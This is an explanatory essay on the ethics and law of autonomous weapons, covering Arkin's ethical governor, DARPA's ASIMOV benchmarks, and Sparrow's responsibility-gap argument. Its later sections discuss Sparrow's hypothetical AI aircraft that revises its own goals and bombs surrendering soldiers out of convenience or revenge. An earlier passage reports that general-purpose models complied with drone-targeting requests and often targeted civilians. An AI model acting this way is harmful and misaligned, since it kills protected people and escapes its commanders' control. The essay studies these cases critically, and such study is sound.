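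| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The designers called these values purely hypothetical, so it would be unfair to criticise them as doctrine. But any working version would need similar values, and someone would have to make the moral judgement in every cell before take-off. Someone would also have to assign each target a number and decide how many deaths separate "low" from "medium", which the design does not specify. Raising a target from 3 to 4 changes nothing in this table, but raising it from 4 to 5 removes the ceiling, even though the legal ban on excessive harm has no exemption for the most important targets.

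### The cemetery and the convoy

The researchers tested the governor in a simulation in which a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs patrolled a fixed route. It could attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. The targets had a necessity rating of 2. To ensure the governor was used, they set the drone to try to attack every enemy it identified.

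In the first scenario, the drone finds enemy fighters attending a funeral in a cemetery. The software establishes that it has identified the target, that the target is in a kill zone and that it is near a cultural landmark. The target's proximity to the landmark triggers a prohibition, so the governor blocks the attack and reports why. The scenario re-enacts a real event from 2006, when the US military made the same decision and declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

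The formula does not refer to mourners, though many people would give their presence as the reason not to attack. If the same funeral took place in an open field, this prohibition would not apply, and the governor would treat any civilians present as possible collateral damage. The rule can also be too strict, since it would protect fighters who had set up a mortar beside a museum, although the law can allow an attack on cultural property that the enemy is using for military purposes.

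In the second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. Nothing prohibits an attack on the convoy itself, and the rule about convoys obliges the drone to engage it. The software starts with a bomb and rejects the release points that would damage the hospital. It also rejects those that would damage the apartment building, because that damage would exceed the limit for a target of this priority. It then finds a release point that spares both buildings, and the governor permits the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

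A human commander might well do the same, but the result depends on several choices people made. A necessity of 2 permits only low collateral damage, so the possible deaths in the taxi must count as low. The researchers assumed that a bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. For a Hellfire missile, the figures were 20 per cent and 20 feet. A missile might therefore have spared the taxi, though it would probably have failed to stop the convoy. The published algorithm doesn't compare the two weapons, because it stops at the first one that falls within the limit, so the order of the search also affects the result. It also has no step for waiting to see whether the taxi drives away.

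Arkin says that the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of "double intention" guides the search. The principle requires an attacker to try actively to reduce civilian casualties and to make some sacrifice to do so. The algorithm fits this poorly, because once the expected harm is below the limit, it puts destroying the target ahead of reducing the harm further. A programmer could change this by making the algorithm compare all the weapons, but would then have to decide how much chance of success to give up for each life spared.

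### The responsibility advisor

A second program, the responsibility advisor, is meant to make clear who is responsible for the robot. It takes the operator through five steps before a mission. She enters her name, military identity number and date of last training, which the program verifies. She then chooses a mission from a list approved by her commander. The program shows her a plain-language description of each obligation to use lethal force, with news reports of relevant cases, and she ticks a box to accept it. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since her training. Finally, she types her name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the program passes the rules to the governor.

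The operator can cancel an attack alone and immediately. Permitting an attack that the governor has blocked requires two people, ideally the operator and her immediate superior, who must acknowledge every rule they are setting aside. The program also notifies military lawyers. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the option to permit blocked attacks, so that the system can err only towards holding fire. If the option is included, they regard the robot as an extension of the people who use the override, and those people must accept full responsibility.

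To test the program, an experimenter posed as a naive user and planned two missions. One was the cemetery scenario. The other was based on a video in which a helicopter crew fired on three insurgents planting a bomb and was then told to kill the one who was wounded. The advisor displayed the right rules both times. This shows that the software worked as designed, but not that it would change anyone's behaviour, which the researchers planned to study separately.

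The advisor produces a good record of who accepted a mission, but ticking boxes may not make operators think. Most people have accepted a software licence without reading it, and an officer preparing her fourth mission of the day might treat these screens the same way. Even a careful operator accepts a damage table and formulas that other people wrote. Arkin and colleagues recognise this, and say that the people who write the rules and those who translate them into code are also responsible.

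Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers who submit such projects get "little or no feedback" from the Department of Defense, and that he did not know whether the department would use his.

### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that no list of rules can capture human moral judgement. They think it requires abilities such as moral imagination, seeing that a fact matters morally, or revising one's principles and one's views of particular cases in light of each other. They hold that robots cannot have these abilities even in principle, and so cannot replicate moral judgement.

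Arkin accepts part of this, acknowledging in his UNODA chapter that ethical principles are usually abstract and often conflict, that their terms mean different things in different contexts, and that it may be unclear what action they require. He answers that war is a special case because states have already agreed on written laws, so a robot would need only the rules that soldiers must already obey, rather than a complete moral theory.

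Writing the laws of war as software works fairly well for the parts that resemble a list. A programmer can write a rule against bombing hospitals and supply a map of them. It works much less well for proportionality, which has no agreed weights. The governor's table does not solve this problem, because it records a judgement that people made in advance, like the fixed limit on deaths in the bakery example. This supports the philosophers' claim more than it refutes it. The machine applies the result of that judgement but cannot detect when a case is too unusual for the table.

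The objection has less force against software that can only forbid attacks. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian tool that identifies people and objects that forces may not target and leaves the decision to attack with a person. If such a tool misses an unusual reason for holding fire, the person can still act on it. But people may come to assume that anything the tool leaves unmarked is a legitimate target.

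### What learned models change

In 2009, putting ethics into a machine mostly meant writing rules. Large language models, which spread widely from 2023, learn from huge numbers of examples instead, and can respond to situations that no programmer foresaw. Someone could describe the funeral in the open field to one of them and reasonably expect the answer to mention the mourners. This undermines one step in the codifiability argument, the inference that machines can't imitate moral judgement if it can't be reduced to rules, because machines no longer depend on people writing the rules down.

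Models can also help revise rules. In Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues' *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a language model starts with a rule for robots, invents a situation that tests it and then amends the rule to make it more general. This resembles, perhaps only superficially, the back-and-forth between principles and cases that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser thought machines could not manage. The resulting question also goes into a set used to test other models, so a model helps set the standard by which models are judged.

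The philosophers could reply that imitation is not judgement, since the model has no moral experience. For someone deciding whether to use the system, the more pressing problem is that a model that answers familiar questions well may still answer unfamiliar ones badly. Arkin and colleagues excluded this kind of learning from the ethical parts of their system because they wanted an operator to be able to inspect every rule, and they allowed changes only between missions. A learned model might handle the funeral better than the governor does, but nobody could inspect and approve its rules beforehand.

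Combining the two approaches might keep some advantages of each. *Teaching AI What It Should and Shouldn't Do* (2024), from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, calls for more work on expressing laws, policies and norms in logical programming languages that AI systems can use. A learned model could interpret the scene while explicit rules limited what the system was allowed to do. That would be close to Arkin's design with better perception, and people would still have to choose the values in the table.

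### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second objection, which would apply even if a robot made fewer mistakes than people. They imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill members of a particular ethnic group. He attacks only lawful targets and obeys every rule, but something is still wrong with what he does, because he acts for terrible reasons. A robot has no hatred, but it cannot act for good reasons either, so they think its decisions would always be morally deficient in at least one respect.

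Most people would probably rather not have the racist in their army, but his reasons may not be all they object to. He is also dangerous, since he might stop obeying the rules once nobody was watching. If we could be certain that he would always obey them, and that replacing him with a kinder but clumsier soldier would kill ten more civilians, the case for keeping him would be strong. The objection shows at most that a robot's lack of reasons counts against using it, but not that this outweighs the lives a more accurate robot might save.

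Whether the reasons have to be in the machine is also debatable. A guided missile has no reasons for following its course, so we look at the reasons of the person who launched it. We could likewise look at the reasons of the people who chose the governor's rules. This defence is weaker for a learned model, because its behaviour may not reflect any particular person's decisions. Replacing rules with learning therefore helps with the first objection but makes the second harder to answer.

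A practical version of the concern seems stronger. Software that spares a funeral because it is near a landmark will not spare one in a field, though a soldier who holds fire because people are mourning probably would. Acting for the right reasons is valuable partly because it makes good behaviour more likely in situations nobody planned for.

### Whether death by machine violates dignity

Other critics object on behalf of the people being killed. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that states have a duty not to authorise machines to start using lethal force unless a human has determined, in every case, that it is legitimate. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots in 2013, partly because he thought machines without morality or mortality should not have power over life and death. Outside human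 rights law, Camosy (2026) objects in *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* that putting human lives at the mercy of robots goes against the principles of our civilisation.

An obvious reply is that people already die in undignified ways in war. An artillery crew rarely knows anything about the people its shells will hit. It's hard to see why being killed by a carefully controlled robot would be a greater insult than being killed by a soldier who despises you.

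This reply answers only part of Asaro's argument, which concerns the decision more than the manner of death. Somebody chose to fire the artillery at that place and could have chosen otherwise. If a robot selects the target, there may be nobody who considered whether these particular people should die. But the same complaint applies to some human decisions. An officer who approves a strike because the expected deaths are below a fixed limit hasn't considered the people in the taxi as individuals either. If dignity requires such consideration, it also rules out much of what armies already do.

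Evidence about error rates cannot settle this disagreement. People who think that only a person may decide to kill will not change their minds because a robot makes fewer errors, and those who care mainly about the number of deaths may find that objection self-indulgent. The objection gives no reason to avoid software that stops people from firing, and a governor might be most useful in that role.

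Elke Schwarz thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on making weapons comply with the law. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs in September 2026, she would rather ask whether current developments are leading to a more violent future. Arkin gives some support to this concern when he lists the military's motives for using robots, which include doing the same missions with fewer soldiers and fighting over larger areas. If robots halved the number of civilians killed per strike but led commanders to order three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half.

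### Telling civilians from fighters

The governor's designers assumed that robots would eventually identify targets accurately despite the confusion of war. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey has long disputed this. Cameras and other sensors may fail to distinguish a fighter from a civilian, especially when fighters wear no uniform. The law also gives programmers little guidance, because it defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant. Above all, Sharkey argues, recognising a threat often requires understanding what people are doing and why.

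Better sensors help with the first problem but do little for the last. The governor can hold fire when its certainty is low, but this protects civilians only if its estimates of certainty are accurate. If the system wrongly assigns a 95 per cent probability that a farmer with a shovel is a fighter, the certainty check will not prevent an attack.

Sharkey's criticism concerned what machines could do at the time, so it could become outdated, but recent evidence suggests it still holds. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026) reports that leading AI models usually complied when asked to find people and targets in drone and satellite images, and often targeted civilians. These were general-purpose models, and specialised military software might do better. People don't set a very high standard either. The Australian trainees, for example, mistook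 a camera for a weapon. A fair comparison would give soldiers and software the same images and rules, and count the civilians each would have shot.

### ASIMOV and the measurement of ethics

A military would need a way to test whether software like the governor is good enough. DARPA began trying to develop one in 2024 with a programme called ASIMOV, after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how well an autonomous weapon performs in it. It does not build weapons or the algorithms that control them. The New Republic reports that DARPA's 2024 budget request included $5 million for the work, with $22 million to follow in 2025.

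DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), outlines two 12-month phases. Contractors had to break down the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things a computer can measure in a simulation. The results would feed into "autonomy readiness levels", modelled on the scales engineers use to rate how close a technology is to being usable. By the end of the second phase, a benchmark should be able to score 95 per cent of the relevant situations and give the right score 95 per cent of the time when small details change.

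The second target is less demanding than it sounds, because it only requires a benchmark to be consistent. In DARPA's example, a benchmark that gives the same score in 30 out of 50 similar situations has a repeatability of 60 per cent. A benchmark could be perfectly repeatable and still give the wrong score every time. Showing that a score is correct would require an independent way of knowing how ethical the behaviour was, which was the original problem.

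DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts in December 2024 and quoted the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, as saying, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The contractors included the arms manufacturers Lockheed Martin and RTX, the software companies Kitware and CoVar, and the University of New South Wales. Kitware (2024) said its contract was worth $3.9 million. CoVar (2024) planned to develop a new mathematics of ethics, with ratings for how challenging each scenario is.

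Asaro told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative" and that people develop moral character over a lifetime by making poor decisions and learning from them. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, defended the attempt, saying it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. Deane-Peter Baker, a researcher on the New South Wales team, saw a different benefit, saying in ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) that the project would evaluate particular systems, whereas the international debate had stayed general.

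By late 2026, researchers connected with at least three of the contractors had published papers. The most developed is *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes et al., 2026), from Kitware and its partners. It divides the five principles into 135 measurable observations and scores a simulated drone on them. Each observation has a difficulty from 0 to 100. In the paper's worked example, the difficulty of recognising vehicles is the lowest of four scores, for time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. If light rain scored 20 and the other three factors scored higher, the difficulty would be 20.

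Factors such as fog make it harder to see, but not harder to decide what is right. DARPA's call said the objective was to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they recognise objects. The framework can do more than the example suggests. It can also vary the number of bystanders, and it can give the drone perfect information to test its reasoning separately. Still, calling fog an ethical difficulty risks presenting a test of perception as a test of ethical reasoning.

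Oddly, a drone can also raise its score by failing an observation, because its score in each run is the lowest difficulty among the observations it passed. In Diller and colleagues' example, a drone passes three observations with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, so it scores 30. In a second run it fails the easiest one and scores 50. Its average score is 40, with a separate confidence figure of 83 per cent. If it had passed all three both times, its average would have been 30, with 100 per cent confidence. A busy commander might look only at the average score, though an expert would read it together with the confidence figure.

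The test still helps to separate the problem of recognising civilians from the problem of protecting them, which Sharkey's objection can conflate. Diller and colleagues ran a simulated drone that searched for military equipment, such as mobile radars, in 215 configurations. It classified both enemies and civilians well and usually accomplished its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in the easier configurations. They concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

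In the New South Wales paper, *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), Akay, Tolley and Abbass look for a way to weight ethical values without asking a person each time. They acknowledge support from the US Department of Defense but don't name ASIMOV. They assume that someone has already found acceptable ways to measure the values, and they give a value more weight if it varies in an informative way across simulations. They write that casualties should therefore receive less weight if they are high in every scenario. This is a strange way to decide how much deaths matter, though it may help a computer tell options apart.

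Their example compares two invented scenarios for an autonomous weapon. The first scores 15 for protecting friendly troops and 4 for proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. With weights of 0.54 and 0.46, calculated from the simulation data, the first scenario comes out ahead:

- Scenario 1: 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 = 9.94
- Scenario 2: 0.54 × 8 + 0.46 × 10 = 8.92

When Akay and colleagues include a human expert's expectations, the weights change to 0.07 and 0.93 and the totals become 4.77 and 9.86, which reverses the ranking. They take this as evidence that human judgement is important. But their formula gives more weight to whichever value shows the larger gap between the expert's expectations and the simulation, regardless of how much the expert thinks proportionality matters. If the expert's expectation for proportionality had matched the simulation exactly, proportionality would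 have had a weight of zero.

David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has also discussed giving ethical considerations numerical weights. Much can depend on where such weights come from.

The third project involves Arkin himself. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an undated paper he wrote with Wagner and others, including researchers from Lockheed Martin, proposes scoring a planned use of a weapon with a number and optional letters. A 0 means the use is illegal, a 1 means it meets the legal minimum as defined by a military lawyer, and higher numbers mean it improves on that minimum. The letters cover ethics beyond the law, such as A for deliberately reducing civilian harm and B for honour. The paper describes a method and an unfinished model, without test results.

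Official results are harder to find. DARPA had promised that the work would be public, but the programme's own page, *ASIMOV*, lists aims and no findings. Two 12-month phases starting in December 2024 would end around the end of 2026. Future officers are already encountering similar scores in training. Bartelt (2026), in *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a West Point project on training software that gives tactical decisions an ethical score. A questionable score does less harm in a classroom because an instructor can ask the cadets whether they agree with it.

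Arkin and colleagues return to the convoy, the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi to illustrate their own scale. They don't say what score the 2009 attack would receive. If a military lawyer considered the attack lawful, it would presumably receive at least a 1, and perhaps an A for avoiding the apartment building, but a commander couldn't tell from either score how many people were in the taxi.

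## Sparrow's robot aircraft and who answers for its crimes

Arkin's responsibility advisor has an operator type her name to accept responsibility for a robot's mission. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fairly accept that responsibility if the robot is independent enough.

In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Its sensors work, its orders are clear and it knows what the bombs will do. It also has reasons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may want to frighten other soldiers or avenge robots the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial when an AI does it.

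The army in this story has handed over far more to a machine than Arkin proposed. His ethical governor would have blocked the attack because it applies rules that people wrote, whereas Sparrow's aircraft learns from experience and revises its own goals. Sparrow thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 could not do this and raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), which maps the debate, presents his argument as an extension of one Andreas Matthias made in 2004. Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" and argued that such gaps are bound to arise because nobody can fully predict what a machine designed to learn will do.

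### The argument in steps

1. A force may fight only in ways that leave someone morally and legally responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, or if it learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose its own target, because her orders influenced that choice without determining it.
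4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility makes sense only for something we could punish, and we cannot punish a thing that does not suffer.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for the deaths, and it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow gives several reasons for the opening premise. He says that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Courts also could not prosecute war crimes if they could never identify a culprit.

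Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier. Children make real decisions that their commanders do not fully control, but they do not understand the morality of killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. He thinks machines could reach this stage fairly easily, but that it would be very hard to build one that could be held responsible for what it did.

The argument also assumes that only the programmer, the commander or the machine could be responsible. Sparrow does not consider whether the government that bought the aircraft could answer for the crime, or whether several people could each be partly responsible.

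### Whether every death needs a culprit

Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame. His opening premise rules out only weapons for which it is "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible for the casualties, and he suggests that anti-personnel mines are like this.

One massacre by an aircraft that otherwise attacked what its commander wanted would not meet that description. The argument works only if the responsibility gap also covers the aircraft's ordinary kills, and it covers those only if the commander is never responsible when the aircraft chooses the target. That seems hard to believe when the aircraft chooses the enemy tanks she sent it to find.

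The premise about the machine is more secure. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up or giving it electric shocks, and concludes that none of these would punish it unless it suffered in a way that moved us. If it did, we would have to mourn it as we mourn soldiers, and there would be no moral gain in sending it to war in their place. Someone who rejects his link between responsibility and suffering could still agree with him about present machines. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that an AI system could have free will, in the sense of choosing between alternatives and controlling its actions, and still be unable to bear moral responsibility, because that also requires a capacity to think morally.

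That distinction helps Sparrow answer an objection. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, argues that his argument is incoherent because it describes a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. But children seem to make genuine decisions without being responsible for them.

### Commanders and weapons they cannot predict

Most replies concern the commander. An artillery officer knows that some shells will miss, and she is responsible for the decision to fire if one hits a house. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely inaccurate. He thinks the comparison fails for his aircraft because it hit exactly what it aimed at, and the fault lay in a choice made by the aircraft rather than the commander.

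The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replied in 2019 that commanders do control what autonomous weapons do, and that being in command can be enough to make someone morally responsible. Marcus Schulzke had argued in 2013 that the military hierarchy already divides responsibility among people at different levels, each of whom limits what those below may do. In his view, the people who build a robot, the officers who order its use and the politicians above them can each be partly responsible.

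In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler also thinks that commanders remain responsible, and that any gap in responsibility results from institutions' choices. His example is a US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another through negligence. The navy still removes her from command, because she was supposed to build a crew that acts responsibly without her.

The example shows that someone can have a duty to answer for an event she did not cause or foresee. But removing an officer from her post is much milder than convicting her of a war crime, and Sparrow worries that the commander might be punished unjustly. She could owe the families an explanation, and perhaps have to give up her job, without deserving prison. Navies also apply the principle inconsistently, since nobody lost a command over the Vincennes.

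Whether commanders can fairly be held responsible also depends on what they can know. According to *Meaningful human command* (2023), they must understand the situation and have a reasonable idea of how reliable their sensors and communications are. The paper describes a wargame in which planners can degrade each sensor and radio link to test this. An officer who had trained this way could fairly be held responsible for many failures, but she might still know nothing about an aircraft's wish for revenge.

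Sharing responsibility, as Schulzke suggests, deals with an objection reported by GIGA, a German research institute, that no single commander can bear responsibility that is spread across everyone involved in such a weapon. But it can also give each person an excuse. Marta Bo, a legal scholar writing in the Harvard National Security Journal, quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on strikes that kill civilians. The officer who estimated the casualties can feel that the commander wanted a low number, and the commander can say that she relied on the estimate.

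One remedy is to name the people responsible in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an Australian arrangement in which "Accountable Officers" must document every delegation of their authority and every transfer of accountability. Investigators would then at least know whom to question first.

Sparrow says that keeping a person in charge of each shot would avoid the problem for a while, but he doubts that armies would keep doing it. Combat is getting faster, enemies can jam the radio link, and a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. He also points out that a pilot who approves every shot may depend on software that labels aircraft as friendly or hostile. The Patriot crews depended on their software in roughly this way.

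### Tolerating a known rate of failure

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) approach the question of responsibility through the example of a bridge built for vehicles of up to five tons. If the bridge collapses because a driver takes a seven-ton truck across it, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder used too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. But if it fails in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because making it strong enough would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

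They call the required degree of reliability a "tolerance level". Governments would have to set the level for a robot weapon, engineers to meet it, and commanders to use the robot only in the conditions it was built for. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part and the robot still killed one civilian for every hundred combatants, within the permitted rate, nobody would be to blame for the civilian deaths. Someone might still owe compensation, as a drug company might for a rare side effect of a useful medicine.

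Simpson and Müller accept that robots may cause killings for which no one is to blame, but deny that this makes it wrong to use them. The difficulty is that civilians never agreed to the risk, while the soldiers whom the robots replace get the benefit. To show when imposing such a risk is fair, Simpson and Müller compare ways of reducing a danger that threatens 20 million people. The philosopher James Lenman devised the comparison between the second and third rows below.

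| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most people by endangering a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Help everyone, but some more than others | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

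The third policy saves more lives than the second, but many people would object to it because a minority faces five times its original risk. The fourth is unequal too, but nobody is worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think robot weapons could be like the fourth policy, with soldiers facing no risk and enemy civilians facing less than they would from a human army. They therefore require that robots endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and that the remaining danger be as low as the technology allows.

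This is a good answer for malfunctions if someone can check that it applies, but Bo doubts that anyone currently can. States have not agreed on an acceptable error rate for such weapons, and there are no good statistics on how often human forces hit the wrong people. Tests on one set of data may not predict performance in the next war. The comparison must also cover the whole war, including any extra strikes that commanders order because they have robots.

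### When the machine makes a moral choice

Tolerance levels work less well for the aircraft that bombed the prisoners. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor will fail because it will probably behave next month as it did last month, but they cannot assume this of a machine that revises its own goals. Simpson and Müller recognise this and suggest that their argument about permissible malfunctions applies to machines whose goals people have fixed.

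For more independent machines, they rely on negligence. They reject Sparrow's reading of the child soldier case, citing the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in central Africa. Its leader, Joseph Kony, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out, as are the adult lieutenants who helped him. Giving a weapon to someone who lacks the moral competence to use it is negligent, and so would be giving one to a machine that lacks it.

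The reply works whenever the army knew, or should have known, that the aircraft's judgement was poor. A harder case would be an aircraft that passed every reasonable test and served well for five years before it killed prisoners for a reason nobody had thought of. Simpson and Müller think such gaps in responsibility occur in civilian life. They mention the two ten-year-olds who murdered the British toddler James Bulger in 1993, and assume for the sake of argument that the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder. On that assumption, they think nobody was fully responsible.

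But those parents did not arm their sons and send them to fight. An army that puts bombs on a machine able to change its own goals takes a much greater risk, and it knows roughly what might happen even if it cannot predict the particular crime. So the responsibility gap in Sparrow's case is probably narrow. Even so, if deploying the aircraft is negligent, the army should not deploy it. This argument reaches Sparrow's conclusion by holding the commanders responsible, which he thought would be unfair.

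Sparrow's conclusion does not follow for a less independent weapon. He later argued in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the ethical case for letting machines choose targets in at least some settings is stronger than critics had acknowledged.

### What a war crimes court could do

Killing soldiers who have surrendered is a war crime, but a court would struggle to convict anyone for what the aircraft did. Besides the forbidden act, a conviction normally requires that the accused intended the crime or knew that it would happen. The aircraft intended the killing but cannot be tried, and the programmers and the commander did not intend it. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case against the commander if she had known that the aircraft would bomb prisoners and had sent it anyway.

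Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons, thinks critics exaggerate this problem. A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle because he honestly believes it is a tank has not committed a war crime either. Heller argues that a gap in responsibility for autonomous weapons should worry us only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers.

His comparison fits errors of identification, but Sparrow's aircraft had correctly identified the soldiers' surrender. A human pilot who did the same thing could be convicted of a crime, but when a machine replaces the pilot, the law treats the act more like an accident.

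Bo objects to Heller's argument even for errors. She says the existing gap is a poor standard because it results partly from choices, including laws aimed mainly at intended harm and governments' unwillingness to investigate unintended harm. When she wrote, there had been no prosecutions for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or AI targeting systems.

A commander can also be held responsible for crimes she did not order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, she is criminally liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

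The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by Gerald Mako, says that the doctrine of command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but later calls it a key mechanism for holding commanders liable when they deploy weapons with serious, foreseeable defects. These positions are compatible only if courts agree to treat a machine as something like a subordinate. That is a considerable step, because the doctrine makes commanders liable for other people's crimes, and a machine arguably cannot commit a crime.

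Even then, prosecutors would have to show what the commander knew. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares two standards. In the Blaškić case, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected negligence as a basis for liability and required that information actually available to the commander had put him on notice of the crimes. The International Criminal Court's statute is broader and covers a military commander who "should have known". Malik and colleagues think it would still be hard to convict someone who knew only what a system was capable of, since a fast machine may do harm without warning.

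For Sparrow's aircraft, this means the commander would probably escape conviction for the first massacre. If she learned of it, changed nothing and sent the aircraft out again, a court would have much better grounds to convict her for a second massacre, because the first would have warned her.

### Making the state answer

A government can be legally responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under the international rules on state responsibility, a state answers for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces. Mako thinks a machine's unpredictable actions would be difficult to attribute to a state. Malik and colleagues disagree, at least when the state's own military fields the system. They say the demanding "effective control" test, on which this difficulty seems to depend, is meant for groups outside the state, such as rebels it finances.

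Their reading makes more sense for Sparrow's aircraft. An air force owned it, armed it and sent it into battle. Whether anyone foresaw the bombing affects individual guilt, but not whose aircraft it was.

Victims can struggle to get the state to pay. Mako notes that the state is often immune from their claims. If a case does go ahead, the government may classify the design and training data they need as evidence.

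Rebecca Crootof, the law professor who defended DARPA's ASIMOV programme, has proposed "war torts" as a partial remedy. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, whereas a crime leads to punishment. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains that she would make states liable because an autonomous weapon may do harm without any individual having acted with the intent that criminal law requires. Under her proposal, the families of the surrendering soldiers could claim compensation from the state without proving that any officer wanted the soldiers dead.

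War torts would give the families money and perhaps an official finding about what happened. They might also make governments more careful about which weapons they buy, though a rich state could treat the payments as a running cost. It is less clear whether they would satisfy Sparrow. Relatives would learn from a finding against the state which government was responsible, but he thought they should also learn the reasons for the killing, and in this case only the machine had any.

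### The operator as a crumple zone

Sparrow feared that nobody would be responsible, but in practice the wrong person may get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the person nearest the controls takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

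Bo cites studies of aviation accidents that found investigators and the public still held the pilot responsible as automated systems took over more of the flying. The nearest human operators took the blame for failures of supposedly foolproof technology. The Navy's early response to the John McCain collision, which was to blame the crew, looks similar.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) says the risk is greatest when the human required to be in the loop only rubber-stamps decisions. The duty officer in the bakery example is in that position, and her approval is the easiest thing for an investigator to find. A signed record like the one from Arkin's advisor could make this worse.

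Filler describes the same process from the leaders' side. He warns that AI can work as a "moral car wash" for leaders, who come to see a killing as technically authorised rather than as something they did. When something goes wrong, they can say they lacked the knowledge or control to prevent it, and blame moves down to the operator.

Better records would help correct this, but only if somebody uses them. Filler separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. This distinction also applies to David Omand's claim that logging the weights a machine gives to ethical considerations would make blame traceable. A log could show that someone set the value of civilian lives too low, but somebody with authority over that person would still have to read it and act.

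*Crisis Governance at the Joints* reports a classification by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci that helps show what each remedy leaves out. They distinguish gaps in culpability, where nobody is to blame, from gaps in moral and public accountability, where nobody can explain why something happened, and gaps in active responsibility, where nobody can prevent the harm. Punishing the operator may appear to close the culpability gap, but it leaves the others open if she never understood the system and could not have stopped it.

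### Who is told before the weapon is used

Courts usually act after people have died, if they act at all. Malik and colleagues propose an earlier check for autonomous cyber weapons, which damage computer systems. A government would have to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising one for offensive use, if the weapon might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that reviewers had assessed proportionality, and would list the intended targets and foreseeable side effects. Committee members could then question the reviewers in private, because officials would find it harder to keep up a false story under questioning than to write a misleading summary.

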